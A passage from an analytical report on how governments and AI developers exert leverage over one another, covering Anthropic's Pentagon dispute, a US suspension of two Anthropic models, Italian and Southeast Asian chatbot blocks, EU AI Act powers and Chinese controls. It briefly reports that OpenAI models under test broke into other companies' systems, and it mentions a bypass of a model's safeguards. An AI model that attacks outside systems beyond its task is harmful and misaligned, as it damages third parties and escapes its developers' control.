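A company can also win in court and still be subject to the measure. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had used an unfair procedure but sent the decision back without cancelling the label. Judge Lin went further in Anthropic's case because she found that Hegseth had violated the substance of the law as well as its procedures.

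Litigation has some value beyond its effect on sales. It made the government disclose its four-page justification, concede that no statute supported the boycott, and stop claiming that Anthropic could access deployed models. Anthropic can show those concessions to nervous customers. Its June negotiations produced nothing comparable, and the evidence behind the export order is still secret.

A judgment may also make officials more careful with the next developer, which would lower p, the chance that they will carry out a threat. The D.C. ruling has the opposite effect for companies that sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic warns in its petition that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

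Courts can't restore the Pentagon's demand for Claude. The Pentagon had moved most of its AI work elsewhere by June, and its timetable called for removing Anthropic's products by the start of September. If the full D.C. Circuit eventually cancels the designation, Anthropic will regain only the right to compete for that business.

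## What governments outside the United States can do

Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini come from American companies, so most other governments deal with these developers only as foreign companies selling in their countries. In June the US government used a single letter to remove Fable 5 from every country at once. No foreign government could have done that, but foreign governments can close their own markets, and some have done so within days.

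### Home governments and market governments

A developer's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, senior staff and main bank accounts. It can order the company to act anywhere in the world and prosecute executives who refuse. A market government is that of a country where the developer has only customers. It can tell internet providers to block a website, order app stores to drop an app, or fine a local subsidiary. It can't easily make a foreign company keep serving its citizens, so a developer that dislikes the terms can leave.

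A government that threatens to block a developer's sales can threaten only the sales in its own market. At its May run rate, Anthropic sold $129 million a day. A four-week block in a country that provided 2% of those sales would cost it about $72 million, while a worldwide halt of the same length would cost $3.6 billion. One mid-sized country has little chance of changing a product everywhere, but the developer may gladly make an inexpensive change for that country alone. A bloc that provided 20% of sales could threaten a loss ten times as large as the single country could.

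Four cases show how this has worked:

| Government and service | Start | End | Legal basis | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | March 31, 2023 | April 28, 2023 | EU data protection law | Privacy notices, opt-outs and an age check |
| Italy, DeepSeek | January 30, 2025 | None set in the order | EU data protection law | Withdrew its app from Italian stores before the order |
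| Indonesia, Grok | January 10, 2026 | February 1, 2026, with conditions | A 2020 regulation on prohibited online content | Limits on editing images of people, and written commitments |
| Malaysia, Grok | January 11, 2026 | January 23, 2026 | Communications law, which bans obscene content | The same limits, and commitments to the regulator |

### Italy's halt to ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order against OpenAI under Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to DataGuidance's *Italy*. Article 58(2)(f) lets a regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The order covered OpenAI's handling of data about people in Italy, not the model itself.

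OpenAI itself then withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, so the government never had to test how well it could block an American website. Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (quoted in The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023).

On April 12 the Garante published its conditions (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*) and gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet them. The company had to explain how it processed data, ask new users in Italy to declare that they were adults, and let people object to the use of their data in training. It also had to give people a way to correct false statements ChatGPT made about them, or to have the data erased if correction was impossible. ChatGPT returned on April 28, and DW reported that users had gained more information and some opt-out rights.

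Italy did not require OpenAI to train a new model, so C was small. Under the yielding condition, OpenAI therefore had good reason to agree, even though Italy was a small part of its market.

The Garante was much less successful when it tried to punish OpenAI. In November 2024, 19 months after the halt, it fined the company €15 million. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish regulator.

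Foreign developers can thus partly choose which EU regulator supervises them. National authorities keep an emergency power to act first, which matters most for a sudden halt. But a developer without an EU office can face any of the national authorities, or several at once.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap and capable chatbot. On January 28, the Garante asked it for information. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to do so, and had removed its app from Italian app stores. It also denied that the GDPR applied to it.

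The Garante rejected this on January 30 and ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the website still worked for people who had already registered. DeepSeek stored their data in China and had not appointed the EU representative that the law requires.

The Garante issued its order two days after first questioning DeepSeek. That was fast, but speed was of limited use against this company. The Garante could threaten fines and criminal penalties, but its order was addressed to an office in Beijing. If DeepSeek ignored a fine, Italy would probably have needed help from the Chinese authorities to collect it.

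Another Italian regulator, the competition authority (AGCM), had more success with a smaller demand. It accused DeepSeek of failing to warn users properly about hallucinations, or false answers presented as fact. After months of negotiation, DeepSeek agreed to make its first country-specific chatbot, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). The AGCM (2026) reported in April that users now saw permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, though the AGCM accepted that current technology can't prevent them entirely.

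These commitments would have made little sense unless Italians were still using DeepSeek more than a year after the Garante's order. The company accepted a warning label because it cost much less than moving Italian users' data out of China.

### The blocks on Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is also available inside Elon Musk's social network, X. In early January 2026, people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok* quotes Indonesia's communications minister calling such images a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia blocked Grok a day later.

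The Malaysian and Indonesian governments both said Grok's safeguards had failed. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding stronger ones, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). In their replies, the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse (Michigan Public, 2026). The regulator then promised to keep the block until they had effective safeguards.

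X soon stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also said it would block users from creating such images in places where they were illegal, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Malaysia lifted its restriction on January 23, two days after officials met representatives of X, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

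Indonesia waited for a written commitment before lifting its ban on Grok, which it had imposed over sexualised images. A senior official called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process" (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* also reports that access remained conditional.

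The two blocks were probably only part of the reason X changed Grok. Britain's media regulator was investigating Grok at the same time, with the power to fine X up to 10% of its qualifying global revenue and to ask a court to block the site. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, opened its own investigation of X that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Musk called the British government "fascist", but X still made the change. When several governments in a developer's markets object to the same feature, they can put more pressure on the developer than any one of them could alone, even without a formal agreement.

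The EU has also had a general ban since December 2, 2026 on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### The European Commission's powers under the AI Act

The EU is a market government for American developers, with a much larger market than Italy or Malaysia, and the home government of the French developer Mistral. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones. Since August 2, 2025, those developers have had to assess and reduce serious risks from their models. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later.

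Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers as a sequence that grows more severe:

| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demanding documents and information | First requests on August 24 |
| Article 92 | Testing a model, with access to its source code if necessary | None |
| Article 93 | Requiring safeguards, or requiring the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
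| Article 101 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Anthropic sold more than $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so a fine of 3% of its 2026 turnover could be $1 billion or more. That is about what the company would lose in eight days if all its sales stopped, at the May run rate. A fine of this size would hurt, but a rich developer could pay it and carry on. An order to withdraw a model from the whole EU would be a stronger threat, because the developer would keep losing revenue for as long as the order lasted.

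*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, calls technical discussions with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says it will use formal powers where discussions are not enough. If a developer offers commitments during those discussions, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's June undertakings to Lutnick resemble such a settlement, except that Lutnick could bring back the export controls without following a published procedure.

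The first formal requests went out three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It must send a second request before it can fine a developer that ignores the first, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

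Officials have spoken more forcefully than they have acted. On September 11, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, the Commission was still collecting information. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's hacking incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

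Those incidents may also fall outside the law. The models were being tested when they broke into other companies' systems, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the tests. The Commission could reply that the damage occurred outside the laboratory, and that a developer's duty to control serious risks would mean little if it excluded such damage. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to Euractiv, which suggests that the company thought the law might apply.

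### Why Washington was faster than Brussels

Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic about 90 minutes. The Commission spent the first three weeks of its new powers preparing questions, and more than four months after those powers began, it had not publicly restricted any model. Christoph blames part of the likely delay on a staff shortage. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

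The procedure also takes time. Rules in force since August 10 govern how the Commission opens cases that may lead to fines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a developer can see the evidence in the file and reply in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. Anthropic had neither opportunity before it lost two models in June.

European regulators can act quickly when they use a law with an emergency power. Italy's Garante took two days to act against DeepSeek, which is close to the American pace. The larger difference was in reach, since an Italian order covers people in Italy, while a government's order to a company based in its own country can remove a product worldwide. The Commission also loses some of its leverage when it delays, because a developer that expects months of talks can keep selling in the meantime.

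The AI Act gives the Commission no role in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). If a European army asked Mistral to drop a limit on military use, the company would have to rely on its contract.

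### How China controls its own developers

The Chinese government governs both the home country and the main market of most Chinese developers. Since August 15, 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China has had to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

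A technical standard from 2024 set out what developers had to test before they registered. They had to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions but could refuse no more than 5% of permitted ones. The 5% limit stopped developers from passing by making a model refuse everything politically sensitive.

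Chinese developers know much more about their country's approval process than American developers do about theirs, because the White House framework is unpublished. But the Chinese rules openly control political speech by requiring AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Critics of the American system fear that secret approvals could lead to similar demands.

Beijing also restricts what can leave the country. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus, even though Manus's Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore.

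Governments can put informal pressure on AI developers' staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading Chinese AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A founder who lives in China would find such advice hard to ignore, as an American developer would a request from the White House.

The same rules let the Chinese regulator have foreign AI services blocked if they break Chinese law. American developers have little to lose from this, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China.

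### What no government can recall

Beijing has allowed DeepSeek and other Chinese developers to publish the weights of many of their models. Once people abroad have downloaded a copy, neither Beijing nor any other government can reliably get it back.

The order against DeepSeek from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, covered only the company's processing of Italians' data. DeepSeek's model and code are freely available, as datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* notes. A business in Milan could download the weights and run them on its own server without sending anything to China, which would avoid the Garante's concern about data stored there. DeepSeek would have no part in the service.

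The AI Act's power of recall has the same limit. A developer can easily recall a hosted model by closing European accounts. If the weights have been published, the Commission could make the developer delete its download page and might persuade sites such as Hugging Face to remove their copies, but it could not find every copy already on laptops and private servers. Perhaps partly for this reason, the Act does not extend its exemption from some paperwork for openly published models to the most powerful ones.

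Governments can still ban civil servants from running a model, order a cloud company to stop hosting it, or punish someone who uses it to commit a crime. These measures can reduce a model's use considerably, but they work poorly against a determined person with a small model on a private computer.

A developer's home government also keeps control over future releases. Beijing could forbid DeepSeek to publish its next model, and the copies already abroad would slowly become outdated. Published weights therefore protect foreign users against a sudden loss of access but don't guarantee them the best model in two years.

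Publishing a model's weights also makes safety problems harder to fix. If researchers discover that an open model gives useful help to hackers, its developer can release a corrected version, but attackers can keep using the old one. Anthropic was able to add a filter to Fable 5 for every user in June only because it had kept the weights private.

### Foreign reactions to the June suspension

European politicians responded angrily to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The European Commission said the suspension showed why the EU needed technological autonomy, according to Jones's *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive* (2026). The French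 AI and Digital Council, an advisory body in Paris, warned against downplaying the event in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) and urged European states to control their digital dependencies.

Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak for the cybersecurity risk they posed. AI Frontiers disagreed, arguing that Europe's defenders need strong models too. The EU had already waited about two months longer than American organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model.

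The immediate harm was probably small. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale and could do many of the same tasks, and the best open models were only months behind. European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public services. AI Frontiers correctly predicted that access would return, partly because the order also shut out foreign employees whom Anthropic needed to develop its models.

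Indian developers also lost the models overnight, according to Constantin, and the suspension fed a debate in India about building domestic AI. Like the Europeans, they had done nothing to provoke the order, and their government could not lift it.

There is much less evidence of what customers did afterwards. The public response was mostly calls for independence and spending proposals, and no published figures show how many foreign customers moved to European, Indian or Chinese models because of the suspension. RANE's warning about Chinese competition was a forecast made in June. According to AI Frontiers, many companies already chose Chinese models because they were cheaper, so a later rise in their use would not by itself show that the suspension had caused it.

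Anthropic's total sales grew by about 48% in the following quarter, which rules out a mass departure of customers overall. But strong American growth could have hidden losses among foreign customers. The best test would compare the same foreign customers' spending before and after June with that of similar American customers.

Building an alternative would be slow and expensive. AI Frontiers notes that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still had not matched OpenAI or Anthropic. The commentary therefore recommends that Europe also make itself harder to cut off. Developers are short of computing power, and Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent some from its rival xAI. If Europe hosted a large share of the data centres that American developers use, cutting Europe off would hurt those developers more than it would now.

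American AI depends on advanced chips, and making them relies on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. As the home governments of those companies, these countries' governments could restrict exports in return. But the effect would be slow, because withholding chip-making equipment would affect chip production in future years and leave today's data centres running. The countries' own exporters would also lose some of their best customers.

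## What gives a government or a developer the upper hand

In June the US government took Fable 5 off the market within hours. Removing Claude from the Pentagon took about seven months, and Anthropic never accepted the contract terms that started the dispute. Some commentators think the state wins such contests because it controls territory, law and force. Others think developers are gaining power because governments need their models and expertise. Still others think the result depends on how easily each side can replace the other.

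### The argument from force

Technology analyst Ben Thompson made the bluntest case for the state in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, days after Hegseth announced the designation. He called international law "fake" because nobody can enforce it against a powerful country, and he thought the same logic would apply to a company whose technology became powerful enough. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argued that if AI matters that much, a company that decides how the military may use it is building a rival centre of power, which the United States will not tolerate.

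Thompson thought that either Anthropic would accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. He did not want Anthropic destroyed, and he admitted that current models did not yet rival the military.

*Who Governs the Machine?*, Tsiporah Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, makes a more practical argument for state control. If every supplier sets its own limits, a military operation might comply with one supplier's policy and violate another's. Commanders would also have to interpret vague terms such as "weapon" during a crisis. This problem grows as the Pentagon buys from more developers, which may help explain why Hegseth wanted the same "any lawful use" clause in every contract.

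In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, former White House adviser Dean Ball rejected the government's methods. He agreed that a company probably should not use a contract to set military policy. But he pointed out that suppliers routinely limit what the military can do, for example by forbidding the use of a communications service in certain countries.

Ball described Hegseth's contractor boycott as an attempt at "corporate murder", although he expected Anthropic to survive it. He thought the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and written a purchasing rule against such restrictions in classified work, which would also have covered subcontractors. Birchtree, a technology blog, was more scathing about Thompson and said that appealing to who has the guns was a wild argument for a technology commentator to support.

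Neither of Thompson's outcomes has happened so far. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and its chief executive, and its sales multiplied. The California court stopped the boycott and the government-wide ban, so the law limited what the government could achieve by force. But Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours even though many lawyers doubted its legality, which fits Thompson's view much better. His prediction about models that rival an army has not yet been tested.

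### The argument from dependence

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal, who studies technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the leading developers "indispensable partners for states". He points out that most of the money and knowledge behind AI is now private. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private US investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

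Developers also understand their models better than regulators do, so a government may fail to notice a dangerous new ability. Segal adds that technology companies could cut a weaker state off from their models during a dispute over tax or regulation. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls a world shaped partly by such companies "technopolar", though he had always expected governments to fight back.

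Pope Leo XIV raised the same concern in May in his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. According to Fried, the pope wrote that the private companies behind new technology have more resources than many governments, and denied that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. At the encyclical's presentation in the Vatican, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that AI developers cannot set the ethical limits of their own systems alone, because competition and money influence their choices.

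The June suspension supports Segal's point about expertise. Amazon's researchers found the bypass, and Anthropic's engineers trained the filter that fixed it. According to Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball said that the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, had been under a stop-work order for most of the dispute. Anthropic says CAISI tested the improved safeguards, so the order cannot have stopped all of the centre's work. But if Ball is right, the government made its shortage of expertise worse.

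Anthropic's greater expertise did not prevent the suspension, however. Officials can forbid a model without understanding it well.

### The argument from replaceability

In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, published on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argued that the Pentagon could easily find another supplier because AI models are "increasingly commodified", meaning that customers can swap one for another. Users preferred the best models to lower-ranked ones only about six times out of ten. The Pentagon had already deployed dozens of models with openly published weights, which it could run even if every large company refused to sell to it.

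Anthropic could also replace the Pentagon as a customer. Schneier and Sanders argued that the company's refusal might win enough trust from other customers to make up for the lost contracts. Apart from the government's threats, they thought the split was probably the best outcome for both sides.

Others expected replaceability to hurt only Anthropic. *Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, stressed that developers compete for classified work, which it described as a lucrative and dependable market. A commentator who publishes as daveshap wrote that Anthropic had confused having principles with "having cards". He thought neither the military's dependence on Claude nor the industry's sympathy gave the company real leverage.

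The prediction by daveshap that Anthropic would comply has not come true, probably because the Pentagon paid the company so little. But daveshap was largely right about the Pentagon, which found other suppliers willing to accept its terms.

Ball's essay explains why interchangeable models could also weaken the US government. If foreign customers can easily switch, they have good reason to avoid American suppliers, since Washington might cut off access. If American models are too far ahead for them to switch, the government has antagonized the industry building an extremely powerful technology. Interchangeable models therefore help the government as a buyer but make its control over access less valuable.

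Segal and Schneier can both be right, because a government can depend heavily on AI developers in general and still be able to replace any one of them. The Pentagon's experience with Claude fits this description.

### How much the government depended on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only leading model available for classified work. Officials monitoring the seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had Claude on their screens, according to a Semafor report that Thompson quoted. Segal writes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk while Claude was supporting US operations in Iran.

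The Pentagon could not stop using Anthropic's models immediately. Up to a third of its AI workflows still relied on them in mid-June, and it had not finished moving off them when its 180-day deadline passed on September 1. On September 10, Emil Michael said the move was about 90% complete for classified work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By October 5, the BBC had learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

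Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on any single model, because the best developer changes "every month" or even every week. He also said that soldiers liked newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. His account is weak evidence about quality, since he had led the dispute with Anthropic and had an incentive to call the change a success.

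Another official told Vincent that Claude did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed restrictions on the Pentagon's platform, such as the lack of tools for building AI agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

The government also stayed interested in Anthropic after the ban. In April the company introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected partners. The partners included Apple, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. In June federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5, a later model. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in many sensitive settings.

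These dealings suggest that officials will return to a developer they distrust when it has something they badly want. They do not show that Anthropic could dictate its terms, because the public does not know what the agencies offered or accepted.

### Revenue and other suppliers

A government has more leverage when its order affects more of the developer's revenue. The Pentagon contract was small for Anthropic even in February, and by late May its yearly ceiling would have been about 0.2% of the company's revenue run rate.

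Growth makes a single contract less important to a developer but increases what it stands to lose from a broad order. A halt to all sales would have cost Anthropic about $38 million a day in February and $129 million a day in May. Thompson saw this as a reason to compromise, writing that the company's soaring revenue made an agreement with the government more important.

Anthropic's customer base also broadened during the dispute. Quartz reported in April that more than 1,000 customers were each spending at least $1 million a year, twice as many as in February. Such a company can more easily withstand one angry customer, but it has more to lose from an official who can affect all of them at once.

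The Pentagon's strongest advantage was the number of other companies willing to sell to it. OpenAI had a deal ready, and generals and investors began calling small defence start-ups, according to Stone (2026), *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*. The Pentagon later signed classified deals with six leading AI companies, according to a headline in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground*.

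The Washington Examiner piece argues that even with a willing supplier, the government is paying for AI it does not fully control. Having several suppliers reduces the harm if one withdraws, but the Pentagon still needs someone to train its next model.

### Weights and the threat to move abroad

Possessing Claude's weights gave Anthropic less leverage than one might expect, because the Pentagon had working copies that Anthropic could not switch off. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it looked for replacements, which made it much easier to break with the company. If Anthropic had hosted the military model itself, the Pentagon would have needed its cooperation throughout the phase-out. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help, but a less willing developer could have demanded something in return.

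Anthropic had full control of Fable 5 and could withdraw it from every user. That made the June order easy to enforce, because officials only had to send a letter to one company. Control over a model protects its developer from customers and rivals, but it can make the developer more useful to its home government.

An American developer could threaten to escape this pressure by moving abroad, but the threat is weak because so much of what it needs is in the United States. Segal estimates that in May 2025 the country had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power used for AI. China had 15%, and the rest of the world had about 10%. The Economist's *AI has granted America vast new power* (2026) describes the US government as the gatekeeper to both the best models and most computing power.

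Moving would also take longer than a government needs to stop it. The developer would have to find data centres, persuade its staff to leave, and take its weights abroad. The Commerce Department could try to block that transfer with an is-informed letter, and it would have a better legal argument than it had in June because the weights themselves would leave the country. The new data centres might still need American chips, and the developer would still want American customers. Even a completed move may not put a developer beyond its home government's reach, since China examined the sale of Manus after the company had left for Singapore.

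Anthropic does not appear to have threatened to leave the United States. It could more plausibly build some of its new data centres abroad, which would give it somewhere to grow if relations with the government worsened. But its leaders, staff and main customers would still be subject to American law.

A developer has more leverage when the demand comes from a foreign government. DeepSeek could leave the Italian app stores and continue its business in China. A company loses little by leaving a small market, so its threat to leave is credible.

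### Support from rivals, staff and investors

Developers could resist a government more easily if they all refused the same terms. The Pentagon would then have to use open models or build its own. But each developer has an incentive to accept, because the first to do so gets the business the others refused.

OpenAI wanted the same limits as Anthropic but took the Pentagon's work when Anthropic lost it. Even if OpenAI's contract protects those limits, the deal made it much easier for the Pentagon to punish a company for insisting on them.

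Six hundred Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company not to give in to the Pentagon, but the company signed a contract with it anyway. Andreas Kirsch, who is campaigning for union recognition there, says the contract's vague wording lets the Pentagon do what it wants. Mowshowitz thinks the employees would have had influence only if they had been willing to strike or resign. A letter does the company little harm, but losing hundreds of researchers could delay its next model.

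Four technology trade associations supported Anthropic in court. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they argued that the government had turned a contract dispute into a threat to the whole industry, and warned that their members would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk.

That warning would be more convincing if companies had stopped bidding for military work. The six classified deals suggest that the largest AI companies weighed the risk and decided to sell. An association can criticise the government without exposing any one member to retaliation, but it cannot stop its members from competing for the contracts.

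Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, gave a harsher explanation for companies' silence in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. He wrote that every American company should be protesting loudly, and that those staying quiet were "too scared they'll be next". Fear and commercial advantage would both lead a rival to keep quiet, so one can't tell from its silence which mattered more.

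Anthropic could not count on its investors either. Amazon, one of the largest, reportedly took the Fable 5 report to the White House. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst interviewed by Roytburg, said Amazon was behind in building the best models and would not suffer much if the leading developer had a setback. Another analyst, David Linthicum, thought Anthropic was doing itself the most harm by fighting the government.

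In June the clearest support came from outside the industry's leading companies. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the security experts' open letter against the suspension. The signatories brought expertise and publicity, but they could not withhold anything the government needed.

### Political cost

A government may back down if its order angers voters, allies or businesses it needs. Thompson wrote that the supply chain risk designation had dismayed nearly everyone, even people who thought a company should not have a veto over the military. Ball warned that political risk would make investors demand higher returns from AI companies, which would then build fewer data centres.

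Some people directed their anger at OpenAI instead of the government. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate, and downloads of Claude rose 51% that weekend, according to Quartz. This reaction could make another developer hesitate before replacing a rival that the government has punished. But the percentages do not show how many people stopped using ChatGPT permanently, and the Pentagon soon had more suppliers than before.

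The June suspension also angered allies. Fried thinks Washington underestimated the reaction in Europe, where politicians saw proof that the United States could switch off technology they relied on. Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days, but by then Anthropic had also agreed to new commitments, and the public record doesn't show how much the protests influenced him.

Political pressure matters more when few officials can act independently of the president. In late June, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the leaders of most agencies that Congress had tried to make independent. Mowshowitz fears this will make AI regulation more partisan. Congress could still create a specialist agency to judge AI models, but the agency's leaders would know the president could remove them for an unwelcome decision.

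### Four disputes compared

The table shows which side each factor helped in four disputes. The scores are rough judgements, and a dash means the factor had no clear effect.

| Factor | Pentagon dispute | June suspension | GPT-5.6 release | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue affected | Developer: the contract was small, though the designation went further | Government: two models worldwide | Government: a short delay cost little | Developer: Italy was a small part of the market |
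| Other suppliers | Government: rivals accepted its terms | — | — | — |
| Government reliance on the product | Developer at first, then government | Developer: agencies wanted Mythos | — | — |
| Control of the weights | Government: it had working copies | Government: Anthropic could cut off everyone | Government: OpenAI could hold back the model | Developer: Italy could only restrict local access |
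| Moving abroad | Government | Government | Government | Developer: OpenAI was already abroad |
| Industry unity | Government: rivals took the work | Government: rivals kept selling | Government: OpenAI complied | — |
| Political cost | Developer: wide criticism | Developer: anger at home and abroad | — | — |
| **Result** | Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon's business | Access returned after 18 days, with commitments | Wide release after 13 days | Access returned after 28 days, with changes |

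Counting how many factors favour each side would be misleading because some matter much more than others. In the Pentagon dispute, three factors favoured Anthropic at the start. For the military's business, rivals' willingness to sell outweighed all three because it let the Pentagon do without Claude. It did not force Anthropic to change its terms, because the company could do without the Pentagon.

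In the Italian case, three of the factors favoured OpenAI and none clearly favoured Italy, but the company still changed ChatGPT because adding privacy notices and an age check was a small burden. Under the yielding condition, even a weak government can succeed if its demand places little burden on the developer. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing how burdensome the demand is, as well as what advantages each side has.

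### Stopping a model and obtaining one

The cases suggest that governments are better at stopping a model than at obtaining one on their own terms. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia restricted chatbots within days of deciding to act. The Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept new terms and threatened it with two laws, but Anthropic still did not agree.

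A government can stop a model without anything further from the developer, but to obtain one it needs either the developer's cooperation or a substitute. Finding a substitute took the Pentagon months.

But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the Pentagon demanded an unusually large concession. Anthropic said that separating Claude from its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Nobody asked OpenAI to give up anything comparable when it delayed GPT-5.6. A fairer test would involve the same developer facing a shutdown and a supply order over similarly large concessions, but no such case exists.

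The Pentagon failed to get Anthropic to accept its "any lawful use" clause, but it succeeded more broadly, because by October it had several models from companies that presumably had accepted it. If no rival had been available, or if Claude had remained far better than the alternatives, Hegseth would have had to choose between accepting Anthropic's limits and using a worse model or none.

A government can use its power to stop a model to get other things from the developer. Anthropic might have offered some of its June commitments anyway, but the suspension gave it a strong reason to agree quickly. A government that cannot easily force a developer to supply a model may get what it wants by first taking the developer's existing products off the market.

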